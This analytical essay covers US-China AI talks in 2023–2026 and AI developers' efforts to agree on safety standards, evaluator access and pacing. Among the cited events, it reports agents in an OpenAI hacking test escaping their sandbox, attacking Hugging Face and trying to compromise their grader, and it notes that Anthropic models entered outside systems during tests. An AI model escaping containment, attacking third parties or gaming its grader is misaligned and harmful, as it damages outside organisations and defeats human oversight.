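In November 2023 the two governments decided to hold formal talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

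The two sides also seem to have wanted different things from the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Even if everyone at such a meeting is honest, an engineer who asks how often a system fails and hears a speech about great-power relations may wrongly conclude that the other side is hiding something.

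In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side could check whether the other kept this promise, but it was fairly easy to believe, because a government gains little by letting a machine decide to start a nuclear war. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the agreement the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached before the new talks. The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington.

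### One dialogue with two names

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed with Xi to start a new dialogue on AI between their governments. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one. Expectations were low, and Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the first meeting might settle a few basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

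Xi came to Washington in late September. The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would meet by November, and a channel for communicating about "SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House added that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. In its account of the leaders' talks, China referred to an AI dialogue and to jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

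The dialogue has two names, and the choice of words could cause trouble. If American officials use "superintelligence" for all AI, and not just for systems nobody has built yet, an "SI incident" might be a fault in a system companies already sell or something that can't happen for years. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

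Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had worked on the incident channel in meetings with Chinese officials before the summit. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said on 10 November that he hoped the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. But he said that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide".

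### The chip rule and the Shenzhen meeting

Six days later the US Commerce Department announced a rule on which those interests clearly differed. The United States already restricted exports of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but these companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. As WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains, the department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service.

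Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that covered chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of computing power. That is roughly the maximum computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

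The department said that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Bessent, China's main American counterpart on AI safety, therefore led one of the two bodies behind the new chip limits. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule took effect on 19 November. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen the same day.

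American politics may partly explain the timing. Congress was likely to scrutinize the administration's enforcement of its chip controls. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had also resigned on 12 November amid allegations that a woman he was involved with was a Chinese spy. China's foreign ministry called the allegations groundless. Nvidia reappointed him on 23 November, and TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026) reports that Trump had worked behind the scenes for his return.

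In Shenzhen, Xi asked for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account, published in Global Times as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the chip rule.

The next day Bessent described a more specific result, telling an interviewer that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called this one of the main achievements of the trip. Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin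 but offers few results* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what these guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

China's foreign ministry did not mention any limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. Its account does not contradict Bessent's, since a general promise to keep AI under human control could include weapons. But Xi may have only expressed a view that Bessent then described as a firm agreement. If so, the two governments have a new misunderstanding about an agreement meant to reduce danger.

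Reuters expected Trump and Xi to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where they could also discuss their trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027. Trump said in early December that he expected China to be represented at the summit, according to Sputnik Türkiye's *Trump* (2026).

### Sorting the issues

The table applies the full-information test, roughly, to each issue.

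| Issue | What would remain | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about AI accidents | Very little, since neither side wants to mistake an accident for an attack | Information |
| Methods for testing models | Some reluctance, since test results also reveal capability | Mostly information |
| Definitions of terms | A choice between wordings, some of which may suit one side better | Coordination |
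| Human control of military AI | Whatever advantage a side would gain by letting machines decide faster | Uncertain |
| Chip exports | The United States wants Chinese companies to have less computing power than they want | Mostly interests |
| Copying of American models | Developers want to protect what their rivals want to copy | Interests |
| The lead in AI | Only one country can be first | Interests |

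Accidents are the clearest case of a shared problem. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that a cyber incident involving AI could easily look like deliberate escalation when the two powers already mistrust each other. A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina similarly worries that one side might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for an attack.

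A warning channel helps most if the sender uses it early. Suppose an AI system run from country A breaks into computers in country B, and B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A did it on purpose. If A calls it an accident only after B has noticed, B learns nothing, because A would say the same about an attack. But an attacker would rarely warn B before B had noticed anything. If A would warn B first in 60 per cent of accidents but only 5 per cent of attacks, an early warning reduces B's estimate of the chance of an attack from 30 to about 3 per cent.

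However, the channel makes silence more alarming. With the same numbers, if B finds the intrusion and A has said nothing, B's estimate rises to 50 per cent. A may not have noticed that its system had escaped, or may have thought this kind of incident did not call for a warning. The two sides could avoid the second problem by agreeing on which incidents to report. The 1963 hotline carried messages that leaders chose to send in a crisis, but an AI incident channel would also need engineers who notice the fault in time.

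Sharing information about safety tests involves conflicting interests as well as missing information. A government can explain how it tests whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon without revealing how well its best model did. The results would be more useful to the other side, but they might also show who is ahead, and in theoretical models of an AI race, close rivals may take more risks when they know this. The two governments could probably start by sharing their test methods and the results for older models.

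Agreeing on definitions is mostly a coordination problem, unless the definitions determine each country's obligations. If "frontier model" means any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, the country with more chips may have more models to report. If it means a model with certain dangerous abilities, both sides have to agree on how to test for them. Either definition is probably better for both countries than none, but they may prefer different ones, so the choice resembles the standards game.

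Bessent said that the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. This claim is more plausible for nuclear weapons than for air defence or drone swarms, where waiting for a human decision might lose the fight. If a side would gain little by letting machines decide while the other waits for humans, the two governments are in an assurance game and mainly need to trust each other. If it would gain a lot by doing so, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and would need inspections.

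The wording leaves room for both. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve an entire operation or would have to confirm each strike. A promise to involve humans is easy to keep when the parties have not specified at what stage. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

### Chip controls as a test of interests

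Even for chip exports, which look like the most objective part of the dispute, what communication can settle depends on why the United States wants export controls. Suppose the controls lose American firms 2 units of sales but protect a lead worth 1 unit to the country. They also prevent a loss of 4 units if China would use the chips militarily against the United States. The controls are then worthwhile only if Washington puts the chance of such use above 25 per cent, and proof that China had no such plans would end them. But if the lead itself is worth 3 units, Washington will keep the controls whatever it learns about China's intentions.

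American officials have given two reasons for keeping the lead in AI. Bessent called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. This reason rests on fear, which better information might reduce. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins", which suggests that he values the lead for its own sake. He also said he would accept selling China no chips, though he saw the drawback that China would then make its own.

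Officials in the administration have not always agreed. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent was more hawkish. The controls therefore show what one group of officials wanted, and they are better evidence than a speech because those officials were willing to impose costs on American exporters. They do not show that a different administration, or the same one a year later, would want the same thing.

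The concession test gives a mixed result. Washington allows Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, its second-best type of AI chip, under licence. According to Bessent, few have ordered it, because China is trying to develop its own chips. The low orders are weak evidence of China's aims. A country that wanted to win a race immediately might have bought as many H200s as it could, but one planning for a long race would avoid depending on a rival that could cut off its supply.

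China's restraint is just as hard to interpret. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, but Xi gave Trump a warm welcome. China had also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to end later that month. Trump did not publicly offer to relax the chip controls in return. Perhaps Washington did not see China's restraint as a concession, because retaliating would have hurt China too.

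Nobody can yet apply the verification test, since neither government lets the other inspect its AI laboratories. The chip rule helps slightly, as a side effect, because an agreement to limit the training of AI systems would need records similar to those it calls for. Exporters are expected to obtain records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including who owns them. But these would give the United States information about Chinese companies without giving China any about American ones.

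### What each side believes about the other

In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman, a participant in the unofficial talks, says that the American and Chinese governments do not trust each other on AI, and that these talks therefore rest on "mutual interest". Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Reuters before the September summit that the Chinese side was concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. ThePrint, which carried the report, also quotes him as saying that both sides wanted to be able to manage a crisis that crossed borders.

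A government can worry about an AI accident in a rival country even if it understands that rival's intentions correctly. If China thinks that American companies may accidentally lose control of a system, a promise that they mean no harm will not reassure it. It would need to know who can stop the companies and what tests they run. Technical talks are better suited to these questions than to intentions, because outsiders can check at least some of the answers.

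Beijing can easily tell that the United States wants to be first in AI, since the title of the American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins with "Winning the Race". Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in Global Times, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while the United States keeps its technological advantage. Bessent's speeches closely match this description, so the two sides seem to understand each other on this point.

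China's aims are much less certain. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that little in what China's government has said and done supports the idea of a race between the two countries for decisive superiority. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing. The AI Plus plan that China's State Council published in August 2025 is mainly about spreading AI through industry, science and public services.

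Some Chinese companies, however, have much larger ambitions. In September 2025 the head of Alibaba, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal of AI development. A government can let its companies pursue such a goal without announcing it as national policy, and it would have good reason to leave a secret programme out of a published plan. The evidence also comes mostly from before the AI advances of 2026, which may have changed Chinese officials' minds.

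It seems more likely, then, that Washington overestimates China's determination to win than that Beijing misjudges America's. If so, part of the race rests on misperception. But the mistaken belief could become true. If the United States restricts chips because it thinks China is racing, China has more reason to build its own chip industry, and American officials may take that industry as proof that they were right. The chip controls could contribute to this cycle even if the officials who wrote them mainly wanted to protect America's lead.

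China's government may at least be avoiding the mistake Jervis described of seeing a rival as more united than it is. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, says Chinese officials realise that divisions within the American administration are driving the latest chip controls. This gives them a reason to negotiate with the American officials who seem friendlier instead of treating the controls as proof of a settled hostile plan.

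### What unofficial experts have produced

While the official channel lapsed, experts kept talking unofficially. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have led a dialogue on AI in national security for seven years. Edelman says the political relationship, which the participants do not control, has always made progress harder. Kelman's workshops had the same problem, though the participants in the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue are probably closer to their governments' thinking on technical questions than many of his were.

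Scientists have agreed on more ambitious statements than officials. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together prominent researchers from China and Western countries. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed a list of "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. The scientists could sign this list more easily than governments because the scientists did not have to accept inspections or give up a military project.

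Experts have also suggested where officials might begin. The scholar quoted by aisafetychina calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommends narrow subjects, including exchanges on testing, crisis exercises, shared terminology and ways to communicate about incidents. The Center for International Security and Strategy adds biological risks, since neither country benefits if small groups can use AI to make dangerous biological agents.

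Much of this resembles the agenda Bessent described in November. The experts may have influenced the officials, but careful officials might have chosen the same subjects on their own, because they are the least controversial places to start. The unofficial talks have at least left both governments with people who know the other side's vocabulary and have already discussed the problems in detail. That could matter if officials have to deal with an AI accident before they have agreed on the terms of their own dialogue.

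### A start on trust, or a way to gain time

Those who see the summits as a start on trust can point to a fairly steady series of steps. The two governments agreed to talk in May, agreed on an incident channel in September, and at least discussed human control of AI in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthrough, but that analysts valued the working groups it set up because they could help stop disputes from escalating. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reports that some analysts thought the AI channel might matter more than the extension of the trade truce.

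George Chen, a consultant interviewed in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thinks it makes sense to begin with something easy, such as farm trade, because visible results can build trust for harder subjects. In September, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails for fear of losing the American lead, but two months later he announced joint ones. If he meant it, talking may have changed what he thought was in his country's interest.

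The evidence that the two sides are trying to gain time comes mainly from what each did about chips. Garcia Herrero thinks China is using Xi's relationship with Trump to stop export controls from escalating further. China could also use a quiet period to develop its own chips. Zhu Feng, a professor at Nanjing University, thinks that summits are unlikely to bring substantive change and that the United States has already chosen strategic competition. Some American conservatives are equally wary. In *The Trump–Xi Summit*, written for the Heritage Foundation, Harding and Smith (2026) wanted to treat the May meeting as a "compliance checkpoint" rather than a reset.

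The United States may also gain from delay. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making chips, and a calm period lets American companies extend their lead. Both governments may therefore think that delay favors them. One of them is probably wrong, but for now the mistake gives both a reason to keep talking. The danger is that China discovers it is falling further behind, or the United States discovers that China is catching up quickly, and waiting then looks much less attractive.

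Much of the present calm also depends on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were "in charge of things". Trump has two years left in office, and the new Congress that meets in January may press him to tighten chip controls further. The Geneva channel ended when the administration changed. A channel run by technical staff, with agreed procedures and regular exercises, might have a better chance of surviving the next change.

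An incident channel could work even if both governments mainly want to gain time. Even a government that is stalling over chips does not want to mistake a faulty program for an attack and start a war. Insincerity matters more in talks on limiting what each side may build or use, because a government could use the months of talks to move ahead. Chinese officials may therefore reasonably trust American officials' warning about a runaway system while doubting the same American officials' stated reasons for restricting chips.

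## AI developers and shared safety standards

The leading AI companies probably know more about each other than the American and Chinese governments know about each other. The companies publish safety policies, recruit from each other and can test each other's products, but they still disagree about which rules they should all follow. Misperception may be part of the reason, since each company has to guess how dangerous the technology is and how careful its rivals are. But they might disagree even with full information, because a rule that suits one company can weaken another's position in the market.

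### A promise that depends on rivals

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has explained in writing how its caution depends on its competitors'. Under its earlier safety policy, it had promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this included a commitment to pause development. The company dropped the unconditional promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

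Anthropic now makes different promises for three situations. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
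| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| One competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The developer does not promise to delay when the race is close and some rivals are careless, which is when a delay would hurt it most.

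The second promise is the one a party in an assurance game would make, but the word "all" makes its condition hard to meet. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors and is 80 per cent sure that each is careful. If these chances are independent, the chance that all four are careful is only 41 per cent. To reach the two thirds that a company needed in the safety-testing example, Anthropic would have to be about 90 per cent sure of each.

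A company with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs could publish the same policy and never conclude that its conditions applied. Anthropic judges the conditions itself, and admits that it will often lack the information to judge them confidently. Even so, the new promise is easier to believe than the old one, because keeping it would not require Anthropic to fall far behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

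### The call for a slower pace

That same month, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them.

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world lacked the tools to control the pace of progress across the industry, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they wanted to prepare for future coordination and were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

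Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains its headline by saying that any company would lose too much by stopping alone. But that is equally true in an assurance game, and the letter doesn't show which game the companies are in.

The signatories worked for rival companies, so a rule that protected the leading company would not have helped all their employers. This makes the letter better evidence of real worry about the technology than a statement by any one company. Still, the people most worried were also the most likely to sign.

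In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators continuing access to its systems, much like an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

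Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same day and said his company would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. A few days later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

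### Facts and market positions

These executives disagree partly about facts. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, behaving as badly as OpenAI's had, could take over the entire internet. He also thought AI was now speeding up its own development. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) takes the July attack seriously but questions whether a global agreement is needed to stop an agent from escaping a badly configured test environment. Evidence could narrow this disagreement. For example, if agents also escaped from well-built test environments, better engineering by each company would look less adequate.

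Different companies also stand to gain from different rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. If all companies slow down equally, the leader may keep its lead. A company that is behind has more to lose from such a rule, like the weaker state in the model by Roussel and his co-authors, which kept racing when the leader would have paused.

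The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that established companies can afford regulations that would crush newcomers. That is a fair warning about who would benefit, but it does not show that Amodei is wrong about the danger. Likewise, Zuckerberg could have a commercial reason to think companies can manage the risk separately and still be right.

If Amodei and Zuckerberg agreed on how great the danger is, they would probably disagree less about whether to slow down. They could still disagree about who should wait longest and whether to limit research or only product releases. Il Foglio notes that Amodei's first step binds the company that takes it, while his other two would also bind its competitors.

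### What a matched pledge shows

Altman's quick reply fits an assurance game. But a company that expected no enforcement could also have made the pledge to avoid looking less responsible than its rival.

Suppose half of companies are willing to open up if their rivals do, and that 95 per cent of willing companies and 80 per cent of unwilling ones would match a rival's pledge to do so. A matching pledge then raises the chance that a company is willing from 50 to only 54 per cent. How fully the company keeps its pledge is more informative. Suppose that, among companies that matched the pledge, 50 per cent of the willing ones give full access and 40 per cent give partial access, compared with 10 and 60 per cent of the unwilling ones. Full access would raise the estimate to 86 per cent, while partial access would lower it to 44 per cent.

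In October, Anthropic gave employee-level access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with that of Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, at OpenAI.

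| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | Six | Six, for four months |
| **Access** | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and approved researchers |
| **Publication** | Anthropic has no veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices. It may require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs formal confirmation or independent proof before it can publish what staff tell it |

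OpenAI's other agreements are narrower still. METR will examine only the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce has six weeks and is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standard exists for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. thezvi's more serious complaint is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices,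 though such checks were a central purpose of Amodei's proposal.

Commercial secrecy could innocently explain at least some of the restrictions. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*, which relies on unnamed sources, on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish and worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Coe and Vaynman found a similar problem in arms control, where a state that keeps the rules may still fear what inspectors learn. Anthropic became more flexible within days, which suggests that a company can protect its main secrets and still allow broad access. OpenAI's narrower terms are therefore some evidence of reluctance, but weak evidence that it never meant to keep the pledge.

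Outside reviewers need time as well as access. After the Hugging Face attack, two people from METR and a third researcher had only six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

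Anthropic's choice of evaluators has also drawn criticism. The first one it named, the consultancy Accenture, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that no evaluator should have other significant business with the company it examines. An evaluator that hopes to sell the company something else may be slower to publish bad news.

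### Delays and disclosures

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. This was a greater sacrifice than access. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up about half of its lead.

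The delay goes beyond Anthropic's written policy, which promises one only if the company has a clear lead or all its serious rivals are careful. It is also a sunk cost, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the model would otherwise have been ready to train in November. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and described the delay and his other measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The other measures include moving dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow.

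Anthropic now voluntarily waits 14 days before letting a new model that advances the frontier help with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all leading developers. The difference suggests how much of the caution he recommends depends on rivals having to follow the same rule.

Rivals do not seem to have copied the training delay so far. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Those releases came before Amodei announced the delay, so they show only that Google did not slow its releases after the September debate.

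Amodei thinks good practices spread mainly through recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says other companies then become much more interested in that practice. If so, a company that acts carefully alone loses less than it seems to, and cooperation in the assurance game requires less trust. But thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to name such a practice whether or not it influenced them. The other companies may therefore overestimate how much recruits care about it.

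A delay does not show restraint if the company had no choice. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities. A careless company would have had to do the same. Meta's delay of Muse is more informative if the company chose it freely, though a firm may also hold back a product because it isn't ready.

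Publishing incident reports can also carry legal risk. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the revelations about the attack prompted a wave of similar admissions. Rivals do seem to have responded in this case, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into outside organisations' systems during tests. But a lawsuit like California's may make the next company more reluctant to disclose an incident. OpenAI may also have had little choice about disclosing the Hugging Face attack, since the victim could have disclosed it.

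### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic had already tried exchanging information more directly. In August 2025 they published the results of safety tests each had run on the other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models to test how the models themselves behaved.

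Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as its own models. It saw more worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially a willingness to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when they were given conflicting ones, but less good at resisting attempts to get round their safety training. The Claude 4 models did very well on some tests for scheming and very badly on others.

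Such findings are more believable than a company's report on itself. Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to praise o3, and each company knew that the other could check criticism of its models. The exchange was also fairly safe for both companies because anyone could already use the models, so the tests revealed little about who was ahead.

For the same reason, the tests left out the information rivals most need in a race. A company can release a well-behaved model while training a much riskier one in private. By the time the results appeared, both companies had also released newer models. Joint tests of public models can correct a false belief about a rival's competence at safety work, but they provide much less evidence about whether the rival would hold back a profitable model that failed.

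### What the law lets rivals agree

Even companies that trust each other completely may not be legally free to agree on a slower pace of development. The US Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as restricting output or slowing innovation.

Firms in a cartel face a prisoner's dilemma, and competition law is meant to keep them in it, because customers benefit when the cartel fails. With a dangerous technology, the public might be worse off if an agreement between developers failed. But the companies would have the same commercial reasons as any cartel to claim that a restriction was in the public interest, so a court could not rely on their claim alone.

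Under antitrust law, a company can usually decide by itself to delay a model and can announce the delay. Sharing methods for safety tests is probably less risky than agreeing on release dates or the size of training runs. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act treats some joint projects more leniently, but Holland & Knight says it would only partly protect pacing agreements. Antitrust law therefore makes it hardest for rivals to discuss whether they will all hold back together, which is what parties to an assurance game most need to settle.

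*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, sets out four ways for developers to stop work when a model fails safety tests. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with each other to pause, or use a shared auditor and all pause if any model fails. A government could also legally require them to test and pause. Agreements between competitors carry the clearest legal risk, while a legal duty to pause would not depend on the companies agreeing.

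Amodei has moved towards favouring legal requirements. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that in September he asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits. By November he was proposing that regulators have the power to block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. He argued that self-regulation was not enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone.

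### The White House accord

Between those two essays, on 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, each company is to set up internal safety controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

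Zuckerberg signed the accord two weeks after implying that no general slowdown was necessary, and called it a significant positive step. These positions are consistent because the accord sets no limit on the pace of development. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also names no common auditor or testing method, and leaves standards to later meetings between the companies. The companies have agreed that there should be checks but have postponed choosing between rival rules, where their interests are more likely to clash.

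A weak common standard can also replace a stronger promise. When OpenAI announced its four assessors, it said they supported its commitments under the accord. thezvi thinks OpenAI may well have met those commitments, but notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's earlier pledge of employee-like access. The accord calls only for an independent assessment of whether a company's controls work, which is much easier to arrange than that kind of access.

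### Meta and the European code

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, and in July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help them comply. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright, and one on safety and security for the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

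The Commission said almost the opposite, that signing would give companies more legal certainty and less paperwork. Lawyers could test part of this disagreement by comparing the code with the Act. Both sides may have been partly right, since a company can know that the regulator accepts the code without knowing exactly what some of its wording requires. Kaplan also claimed that the rules would hold back AI development in Europe, a forecast that nobody could check in 2025.

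Meta also had more at stake than some of its rivals. It let people download its Llama models and run them on their own computers, so it had less control over later misuse than a company that keeps its models on its own servers. Authors were suing it over the books it had used for training, which gave it a reason to be wary of new copyright commitments. The Commission needed large companies to accept the code so that its new law would look workable.

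Google also warned that the Act and the code might slow AI in Europe, and it had concerns about copyright and trade secrets, but it signed. Google and Meta made opposite choices despite holding similar views of the facts, which suggests that Meta's refusal had more to do with its interests than with its beliefs. xAI's choice supports the same conclusion, because it accepted the safety chapter while objecting to other parts of the code.

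The Act applied to Meta whether or not it signed, so the dispute was narrower than it sounded. By refusing, Meta gave up one way of showing compliance and had to find another. Technical talks with the Commission could help settle what other evidence would be enough, even if the two never agreed on how strict the law should be.
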